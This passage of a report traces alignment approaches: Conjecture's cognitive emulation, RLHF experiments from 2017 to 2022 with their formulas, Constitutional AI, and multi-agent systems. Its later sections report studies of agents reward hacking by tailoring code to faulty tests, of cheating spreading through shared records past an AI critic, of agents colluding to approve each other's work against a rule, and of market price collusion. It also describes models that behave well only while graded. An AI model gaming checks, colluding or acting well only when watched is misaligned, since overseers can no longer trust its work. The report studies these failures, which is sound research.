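CoEm was the fifth and final phase. Leahy and Alfour illustrated it with the tricks that mathematicians use to find proofs, which they mostly learn from one another and seldom write down. They said that collecting such intuitions for software to reuse would be a major milestone. Twenty-one months after the original proposal, they said that the questions of what human cognition is and how to achieve it in software would "have to wait for another day".

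Conjecture released the parts that had least to do with its safety claims. Users could test whether Tactics and CTAC saved programming time, but not whether a system that reasons in human-like steps is safer than a standard model, because standard models were still doing the reasoning. In 2023 the company had blamed the race for holding it back, but now it cited ordinary small-company problems: its debugging tools weren't ready and Empty Language Models cost too much.

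### Voyager as a measured relative

Guanzhi Wang and colleagues at Nvidia and several American universities released Voyager in May 2023, three months after Conjecture proposed CoEm. Voyager shares CoEm's idea of storing abilities as programs that people can read, but it does not try to imitate human thought.

Voyager prompts GPT-4 to suggest a task suited to the character's situation, such as mining coal once it has a pickaxe. GPT-4 writes a short program to do it, and Voyager runs the program in the game. Any error messages go back to GPT-4 for another attempt. When a further check by GPT-4 finds that the task is complete, Voyager saves the program in a library as a "skill" that later programs can use. The model's weights never change, so everything the agent learns to do is in the library.

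Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three other ways of making an agent from a language model. Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items, travelled 2.3 times as far and reached key stages in the game's sequence of tools up to 15.3 times as fast. Without the library, its progress levelled off later in the game. In this game, at least, a better model made a bigger difference than a better design. The full system found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when the older GPT-3.5 did.

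These results all measure Voyager's ability. Conjecture cared about whether people could understand and control what Voyager had learned, so its founders, Leahy and Alfour, looked through the skills from one run. They found that early skills, such as making a chest or mining coal, were sensible, but later ones, such as "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2", were badly designed. Each program was still readable on its own, but the library was becoming the kind of mess they wanted to avoid.

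A reviewer can misunderstand such a mess even when each program is fairly clear. If a reviewer has a 98 per cent chance of understanding each program correctly, and a task relies on 30 of them, the chance of understanding all 30 is about 55 per cent, assuming the mistakes are independent. Conjecture planned to let people catch problems by reading a program before it runs, pausing it while it runs, and studying the record afterwards. It considered a version that could use any computer through the keyboard and mouse "quite unsafe" without such controls.

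Voyager's code was public, so Conjecture or anyone else could have measured how well people understood its skill library, which Wang and colleagues did not do. Programmers could have read the library at several stages of its growth and predicted what each new skill would do in situations where it hadn't been used. Repeating this test with Conjecture's tools would have shown whether they kept the library understandable, and how many fewer items the agent obtained as a result. That would have been a comparable demonstration of the third phase, though it would still have fallen far short of demonstrating CoEm.

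### The end of Conjecture

Leahy and Alfour wrote that their plan assumed humanity would choose not to go straight for superintelligence. One reader feared there was no time for an alternative and wished Conjecture would work on making existing language-model agents follow instructions safely. Leahy replied that CoEm was already a "grubby engineering compromise", close to the minimum needed to do the science properly. He described it as a way for people to stay below superintelligence, and said technical research would not matter if nothing stopped reckless developers from building superintelligence anyway.

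Leahy had been advising ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligence, and he regarded its governance work as necessary for any good outcome. On that view, even an excellent demonstration of CoEm would not have been enough without political action.

In March 2026, fifteen months after the roadmap, Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. He stepped down as chief executive and became ControlAI's US director. It isn't clear from the timing alone whether the main reason was money, technical difficulty or a change of priorities.

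## How human feedback training was demonstrated step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had a much narrower aim than cognitive emulation. Its developers wanted to train a system towards a goal that people can recognise but can't write as a formula, such as a good summary. They did not change the system's architecture. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic published the six main experiments, which began with simulated robots and ended with chat assistants. Each compared the method with a standard alternative.

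### The algorithm

Suppose a user asks why sunsets are red. The model in training, called the policy, writes two replies. Reply A explains how air scatters blue light, and reply B drifts into holiday advice. A paid labeller picks the better one.

After collecting thousands of such choices, the developers fit a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a score r(x, y). Only differences between scores matter. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned them into probabilities with a formula that works like chess ratings, where the gap between two players predicts who will win:

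P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The reward model's loss on one comparison depends on the probability it gave to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −ln P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply)

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being picked. When the labeller picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. When the labeller picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient almost three times as large.

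In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its replies score higher. No labeller has to read these replies, because the reward model scores them. But the reward model is an imperfect substitute for people, so the developers subtract a penalty when the policy drifts away from the model it started as:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes reply y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have written it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the policy that does best under this rule:

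π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the starting model writes reply A once in 100 attempts and reply C, a long string of compliments, once in a million, but the reward model mistakenly gives C a score of 3. If β is 0.5, the best policy writes A about 270 times as often as C. If β is 0.1, it writes C about 6,600 times as often as A. With a weak penalty, training pushes the model toward replies that the reward model overrates. When Ziegler's team removed the penalty, a model trained to write cheerful text produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

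### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues began with tasks whose true score they knew but hid from the agents. Contractors read one or two sentences about each task, then watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and chose the better clip in each pair. The team compared these agents with a baseline trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score, so they could measure how much an agent lost by learning from people instead.

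On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched the baseline. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score, agents did slightly better than the baseline. The learned reward may have helped by also giving credit for moves that usually lead to success.

Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the true score because labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level. The team ran each task only once with human labellers, so luck may explain some of the differences.

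The method also worked for behaviour that nobody had a formula for. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Training an agent on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and, at the US minimum wage, about $36 in labour for 5,000 labels. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did.

When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so their rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the clumsy early play. The team concluded that people need to keep judging an agent as it changes.

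This was a good comparison by the standard set out earlier in this report. The tasks were public and identical for both methods, and the true score showed whether the agents had learned the intended goal. The later experiments on language had no such score, because nobody has a formula for how good a summary is.

### Language models and the labellers' shortcuts

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In one set of tasks, the model continued passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. For each style, labellers picked the best of four continuations 5,000 times. They then preferred the trained model to the original in 88 per cent of cases for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description. They also preferred the cheerful model, in 77 per cent of cases, to one trained on an automatic measure of cheerfulness taken from Amazon reviews.

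Summarisation went less well, despite high scores. After 60,000 labels, labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit and 98 per cent for news. Labellers slightly preferred an even simpler method, copying the source's first three sentences.

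Copying kept the summaries truthful. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written examples. But they suspected that labellers were checking for copied text because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. Researchers and labellers agreed on fewer than half of the four-way choices, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

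A programming bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The model kept writing fluent English, but training now pushed it toward text that labellers would rate lowest. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. They later suggested giving every labeller a way to stop a run.

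In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues set out to fix the earlier problems with labelling. They gave labellers detailed training, answered their questions in a chat room and collected comparisons in large batches. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time on choices between two summaries, compared with 73 per cent agreement among the researchers themselves.

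Labellers preferred Reddit post summaries written by a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Longer summaries accounted for part of the advantage, but after adjusting for length, labellers still preferred the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model in about 65 per cent of comparisons.

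Stiennon and colleagues also trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, even as the reward model's predicted scores kept rising. Eventually, a higher score meant that people were more likely to dislike the summary. Reply C in the example above is a small version of this problem.

Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, or 320 days of work for a single specialised chip, and labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries. The team couldn't afford to have people put the same effort into writing excellent summaries for the rival method to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained with feedback beat a much larger one trained on ordinary Reddit summaries, but not that comparing summaries is a better use of a labeller's time than writing them.

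### InstructGPT and a larger model it could beat

By early 2022, OpenAI was applying RLHF to almost any request its customers might make. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and worked in three stages. First, the contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. They then ranked several replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts trained the fine-tuned GPT-3 to write replies that the reward model scored highly.

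Ranking saved labour, since a contractor who puts nine replies in order settles 36 pairwise comparisons at once. The team also added a term to the objective to protect abilities that the model already had:

objective = average of [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ · average of ln π(z)

The text z comes from the original pretraining data, and γ sets how much the model gains by continuing to predict it well.

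In the best-known result, labellers preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. They still preferred it 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples to help it follow instructions.

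InstructGPT beat a harder baseline, the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the contractors' written answers, about 73 per cent of the time. That rate corresponds to the gap between replies A and B in the worked example. This comparison matters most for judging RLHF because it separates the effect of the rankings and reinforcement learning from the effect of having good examples to imitate.

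The extra computation was small. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second), about 1.6 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The imitation stage took another 4.9. These figures leave out the contractors' wages and the experimental runs, but Ouyang and colleagues say that even with those included, the cost was a fraction of GPT-3's.

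Evidence on safety was weaker than evidence on usefulness. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. When a prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic replies than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when asked to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It showed no improvement on tests of social bias.

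These results make sense given the training instructions, which told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first. The team had mainly shown that RLHF makes a model do what users ask. They said that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it would usually obey users even when this could cause harm.

Ouyang and colleagues also worried about the alignment tax, the performance lost by making a model safer. Plain RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests of reading and translation, and the pretraining term recovered most of the loss. They wrote that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption", and they presented RLHF as a low-tax method. None of the architecture proposals was as convenient for a company as RLHF, which OpenAI could apply to a model it was already selling and then test on prompts from customers whose data it hadn't used in training.

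### Helpfulness, harmlessness and the effect of size

Anthropic addressed harmful requests more directly in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022), which used two kinds of comparisons. In one, labellers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke it into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the training then treated as the worse one.

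Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Training on both sets of comparisons worked much better, especially in larger models. The resulting assistant was still helpful and was much harder to provoke into harmful responses than one trained for helpfulness alone.

The team tested models at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. RLHF substantially reduced the small models' scores on ordinary language tests, but the two largest models improved on tests without worked examples and did about as well as before on tests with them. A team with access only to small models would have concluded that RLHF carries a heavy alignment tax. This gives reason to doubt that a small prototype could have settled the case for any of the architecture proposals. Small tests made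 RLHF look worse than it was in large models, while a small test of linked services in 2019 would probably have made them look better than they later proved to be.

Bai and colleagues checked whether a policy was exploiting its reward model by splitting the comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other to score it independently. The two scores rose together for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, then separated because the policy was increasingly learning quirks of the first reward model.

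The human judgements were a weakness. When choosing between two replies, researchers and labellers agreed only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Labellers also tended to reward evasive replies to harmful requests. The resulting assistant refused many controversial questions, and after an objectionable request it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation.

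### Constitutional AI

In December 2022, an overlapping Anthropic team tried replacing human judgements about harm with an AI's. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 principles in ordinary English, such as preferring what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say, and called the list a constitution. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

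The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful receives a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and typically complies. The developers then prompt the model to point out what was wrong with its reply, and prompt it again to write a better one. After four rounds of this, they train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the improved replies.

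In the second stage, this new model writes pairs of replies to harmful requests. A separate model receives each pair with a randomly chosen principle and estimates which reply fits the principle better. The team trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons between versions of the models. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the constitutional models less harmful than models trained entirely on human feedback. But for this test, crowdworkers were instructed to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. The models trained on human feedback had learned from labels that rewarded evasion, so the change in instructions may account for some of the constitutional models' advantage.

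The experiment also tested the criticism step separately. For large models, asking directly for a better reply worked almost as well as asking for criticism first, and the criticisms were often inaccurate. Models trained for too long began to lecture people or to add stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to their refusals.

Constitutional AI made policy changes much easier, because developers could rewrite a principle instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels. Its developers recognised that this also created a risk, since a company could now train and release a model that few people had examined.

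### What outsiders could check

Every team published its method, but outsiders got less to work with as the models became commercially valuable.

| Experiment | Largest model trained with feedback | What outsiders could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Small controllers for games and robots | Public simulators; videos of the results |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 774 million parameters | Code and trained models at a smaller size; some of the labels |
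| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 6.7 billion | More than 64,000 comparisons; code for running the 1.3-billion-parameter models |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 175 billion | Samples of the models' answers on public tests |
| Bai and colleagues, April 2022 | 52 billion | The helpfulness comparisons, with the harmlessness data promised for later |
| Bai and colleagues, December 2022 | 52 billion | The principles, prompts and sample responses |

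An outsider could rerun the 2017 experiment for the price of a restaurant meal. Nobody outside OpenAI could retrain its largest GPT-3 model, but customers could use versions of InstructGPT and judge the answers themselves. Cognitive emulation had no public method or published results.

### Work that people can't judge

All six experiments relied on people who could tell good behaviour from bad, at least most of the time, so none showed that RLHF keeps a system safe when people can't. That situation most worried the people who proposed the architectures, and several of RLHF's developers shared the concern. Stiennon and colleagues proposed future work on tasks that people can't easily evaluate. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach didn't directly face problems that would arise only with superhuman systems.

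Suppose a model can give either a plain, correct answer or a polished answer with a hidden error. Labellers choose the correct answer when they notice the error and the polished one when they don't. If they notice it 90 per cent of the time, the reward model learns to score the correct answer well above the other. If they notice it only 30 per cent of the time, the polished answer wins 70 per cent of the comparisons and gets the higher score.

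Training then amplifies this mistake. If β is 0.2 and the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, the best policy writes the wrong answer about 69 times as often as the correct one. Collecting more labels of the same quality would only make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong ranking.

Bai and colleagues had already seen a simple version of this at Anthropic. They gave their reward models two answers to a question about American presidential elections, one that admitted ignorance and one that gave a fluent explanation with several wrong numbers. The models scored the second much higher. The researchers had written both answers by hand, so they differed from the text the models were trained on, but a hurried person could easily make the same mistake.

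The same study measured the assistant's usual behavior, not its worst possible behavior. Its authors worried that their training might have aligned the model only on the surface and left harmful tendencies that would appear in subtler situations. Some of RLHF's developers hoped to use other AI systems to help human judges, through methods called debate and amplification, but these six experiments didn't test those methods.

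### Safety research or product research

People have disputed whether RLHF did more for safety or for sales. Its developers stated both motives early on. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that learning from human judgement was important for capability as well as safety. They expected it to correct mistakes that ordinary training couldn't, and they saw language as a step towards methods in which people and AI systems could discuss complicated values.

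Paul Christiano led much of this work at OpenAI. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), published two months after ChatGPT appeared, he defended his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He also expected simple versions to run into serious trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and an AI might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop. He did not think progress on RLHF automatically counted as progress on alignment.

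Christiano responded to the charge that RLHF had mainly sped up the industry by saying that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He argued that developers could get nearly the same results by having models imitate good examples, and could fix many obvious problems with cruder methods.

A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found the post very confusing so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic saw RLHF as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, which the critic guessed was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The critic attributed most of that success to RLHF.

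The InstructGPT results count somewhat against Christiano, because labellers preferred the full method to imitation alone by almost three to one. But a preference among paid labellers doesn't measure how much less customers would have paid for the imitation model. The critic's estimate is also hard to support, because ChatGPT differed from the original GPT-3 in several other ways, including training on written examples, a conversational format and free access for anyone with an account. No experiment has separated their effects on its popularity.

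Another commenter on Christiano's post argued that somebody would have built RLHF anyway. The commenter believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have tried RLHF or something equally good. If developers had not adopted RLHF, the commenter thought, it would most likely have been because cruder alternatives worked just as well.

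If product teams needed RLHF and would soon have invented it, safety researchers deserve less blame for accelerating the industry. They also deserve less credit, since they might have done more good by working on the problems that RLHF leaves unsolved. The experiments can't settle this because they measured whether a model did what the user meant, which safety researchers and customers both wanted.

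### Human graders and automatic graders in 2026

Reinforcement learning in 2026 still uses human preferences, but it now also relies heavily on tasks that a program can check. Developers need people's judgements, or a model that predicts or replaces those judgements, for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear.

An automatic check avoids the errors human labellers make when they are tired or swayed by confident prose, but it can still fail to measure what the developer wanted. Training rewards whatever satisfies the grader, so a model can learn to pass a software test by altering the test, just as the summarising model of 2019 learned to please its labellers by copying.

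Better labels or stricter tests can correct a flaw in a grader, but they would help less if the model had learned to aim at satisfying the grader. Such a model would behave well under a better grader as long as it expected to be graded, and its good scores would be weak evidence of how it would behave otherwise.

One possible test is to teach a model that its grader wants one thing and its users want another, then see whose wishes it tends to follow. Repeating the test at successive stages of training would show whether the tendency grows.

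By November 2026, Christiano had become fairly pessimistic about current methods. He headed the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and had recently joined OpenAI's board, but was speaking as a private citizen. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted) to help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hoped AI systems would find a solution themselves while AI research was accelerating. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers didn't slow down.

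## What measurements of multi-agent systems say about the untested designs

Researchers tested RLHF repeatedly between 2017 and 2022, but nobody ran comparable tests of Comprehensive AI Services or the open agency model. From 2023 on, developers built scaffolds in which several language models plan, check and act together, mostly to improve performance rather than safety. These systems resemble parts of both designs closely enough to provide the first measurements of how such structures behave.

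### Which features match

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes one of these scaffolds in detail. If a user asks for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a lead agent writes a plan and saves it, because the model loses text once its context passes 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The lead agent then creates subagents and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and a limit to its task. The subagents search separately and report back to the lead agent, which decides whether to create more. A final agent matches the claims to their sources.

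| Feature | Open agency model | The 2025 research system |
|---|---|---|
| Separate roles | Planning, criticism, action, monitoring | Planning, searching, adding citations |
| Bounded subtasks | A schedule and budget for each agent | An objective and limits for each subagent |
| Critics | Separate systems compare rival plans | The lead agent judges the results |
| Independent models | Several different systems | Two models from one company |
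| Memory | None between jobs, or records that people can audit | The lead agent keeps the plan and receives every report |
| Choice among plans | People | The lead agent |

The roles and the bounded subtasks match fairly well. Each subagent resembles a CAIS service, although it runs on a general model. The lead agent resembles the broad overseer that Ngo expected any collection of services to need.

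Other scaffolds do have critics. In Voyager, GPT-4 checked whether each program had completed its task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for software flaws in which 45 agents reviewed one another's findings, although all were copies of one model, and a separate arbiter made the final decision.

Agents may become less independent of each other. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many teams of agents rely on elaborate prompts, and predicts that this won't last. Training agents as a team could make them better at cooperating but worse at criticizing each other.

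### What a team adds at the same cost

On Anthropic's own research tasks, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent. Anthropic's figures imply that a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about 4 times). On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic wrote that multi-agent systems "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens".

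*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* comes closer to a fair comparison because it gave single agents and teams the same total number of working steps. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and design. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. On PlanCraft, a set of crafting problems from Minecraft, the same kind of team lowered it from 56.8 to 28.2 per cent, and a team whose members never communicated scored 17 per cent. Across all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average.

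Judging by the logs, the difference probably depends on whether the work can be usefully divided. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at a merger's effect on operations. But a single agent could craft a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, and single agents will pass that level on more kinds of task as models improve.

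The designs weren't perfectly matched on token use. The researchers say that all designs used the same number of reasoning tokens, but they also report that coordinated teams had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, despite succeeding about as often overall. These statements can't both be true if they count the same tokens, so it is safer to treat the designs as matched on the number of steps.

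On that reading, the alignment tax for a coordinated team is probably below 1 on the financial tasks, because the team did better with the same effort, and well above 1 on PlanCraft. No single figure can describe the effect of dividing up work. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that could work.

Adding agents also increases total token use, even when each agent uses fewer tokens. In web development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, while the total kept rising as the team grew.

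### Why debate often loses to voting

There is a theoretical reason to expect little from agents that merely talk. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base it on a result called the data processing inequality. If an agent knows X and sends a message M based only on X, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

where Y is the right answer and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An agent that has all the material and uses it perfectly therefore gains no information from a colleague's message. Real models don't use long contexts perfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when a single agent starts losing track of its material. With equal budgets for thinking, they found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that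 require several linked facts.

Many studies have hidden this by comparing a team with a single answer from one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent answers a debate's tokens would buy:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Five agents debating for three rounds write 15 messages. In each of the last two rounds, every agent also reads the other four agents' messages, which makes 40 readings in total. Suppose the model writes 18% of the tokens used for an ordinary answer, and the question makes up the rest. The debate then uses about as many tokens as 22 independent answers, so a fair comparison is a vote among 22 such answers.

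Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this kind of accounting to nine earlier studies. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but lost that lead in 53 of them when the rival could sample several answers. Against rivals with several answers or a matched budget, teams did 4.2 percentage points worse on average, and did no better in 74 per cent of comparisons. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures can't show how often teams help in general.

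In a new experiment on 250 exam questions, five copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds and got 56.7 per cent right. A vote among 16 independent answers from the same model got 58.1 per cent right with 29 per cent fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy is well within chance. More worrying for safety, the debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent answers. If a design treats agreement among critics as a sign of safety, it would be better to collect their verdicts before they talk.

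Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three conditions under which communication can still improve accuracy: the agents have different evidence, something outside the group checks their work, or their models make different mistakes. Drexler's open agency design is meant to meet all three, with specialised critics, monitors that measure real results and a variety of models. Debates among copies of one model that read the same question meet none of these conditions, so their poor results are only weak evidence against open agency.

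Agents with different evidence can still choose badly if they fail to share it. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the clues to a decision among five copies of Llama, they chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time, worse than guessing among the four options. One copy with all the clues was right 92.5 per cent of the time. In similar tests by Anthropic in 2026, groups of four agents running its model Mythos 5 found the best option in about 85 per cent of cases, while groups running its other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent. Testing the open agency model with weak models in 2023 might therefore have made it look worse than it would with strong ones.

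### Cheating that spreads between agents

None of these comparisons measured whether teams were safer. The largest experiments on that question are in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, Harvard Business School, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions were not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. An agent could honestly submit a correct program that failed the test or report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

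When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. A follow-up traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said the check would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

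Ninety-four per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights were the same throughout. A safety test of one agent on its own would have missed nearly all of this behaviour.

Adding an AI critic to review submissions did not prevent further cheating. The critic approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it cheated as well.

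Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. However, all the cheating in the networks occurred on one programming problem, and none of the 3,055 submissions on another broke the rule. This difference between problems means that the 44 and 2 per cent figures may overstate how much a cheating neighbour matters on a given problem.

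Warnings from honest teammates worked best early. With a warning, the cheating rate was 20 per cent when the record didn't show whether the check had accepted the cheat, but 82 per cent when the same warning came after the check had accepted it. In teams where the record showed no verdicts, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

The models also behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 encountered an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time. Most of the experiments used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the headline figures mainly describe how copies of that model influence one another.

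In 2026 researchers also recorded groups of agents that jointly broke their instructions without anyone telling them to.

These failures don't refute Drexler's argument that people can prevent collusion, because Vaid's teams didn't meet Drexler's conditions. They shared a record, consisted mostly of identical models and had no critics who gained by exposing a cheat. The failures do show that dividing work among agents doesn't make a system safe by itself. They also raise a problem for Drexler's proposal to let some services keep lasting records as long as people could audit them. The record in Vaid's teams was completely readable, and the cheating spread through it. A bad shortcut could spread through an auditable library of engineering designs in the same way.

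### What changes with different models or less memory

Vaid's experiments include a small test of memory. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no cheat before. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, so losing most of the conversation removed most of the effect.

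In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested memory more directly. Two agents checked each other's code under a rule that forbade approval without the other agent's complete log. The logs never fit through the channel between them, so an agent following the rule had to reject every time. But the agents were rewarded for judging the work correctly, which usually meant approving it. Cahyono counted it as collusion when both approved, and saved 45 pairs that had started colluding, 15 from each of three models.

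After the reward stopped, wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every pair. Removing only one kind of memory (the chat, the private reflections or the reasons for past verdicts) left at least some collusion in eight of the nine combinations of model and memory type. Drexler's condition therefore seems to require a thorough wipe, at least for agents that otherwise keep a full transcript.

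Diversity reduced collusion much less while the reward continued. Cahyono replaced one member of each pair with a fresh agent from another developer, and collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. When both agents were fresh, mixed pairs colluded in 38 of 90 runs (42 per cent) and same-model pairs in 21 of 45 (47 per cent). These agents kept their memories between rounds, so they could learn over time what earned the reward.

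This collusion was mild, since the rule was impossible to satisfy and the work was usually sound. When Cahyono let complete logs through and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. They had learned to ignore a requirement but hadn't agreed to pass work they knew was bad. Hiding a harmful step from a human client would be a different kind of collusion.

Pricing games offer a cleaner test of diversity because it is easy to see whether sellers keep prices high. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) placed models from four developers in markets with four sellers and no communication. On a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 100 is monopoly profit, markets of identical Claude models reached 79 and identical Gemini models 72. DeepSeek markets reached 24, and GPT markets showed no collusive profit. Mixing two models didn't reliably reduce collusion.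 Adding Gemini, which set the highest opening prices, made mixed markets more collusive than the single-model markets of their component models. Only a market with one model from each of the four developers was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects from other kinds of difference. When two copies of a model both valued long-term profit, they kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level.

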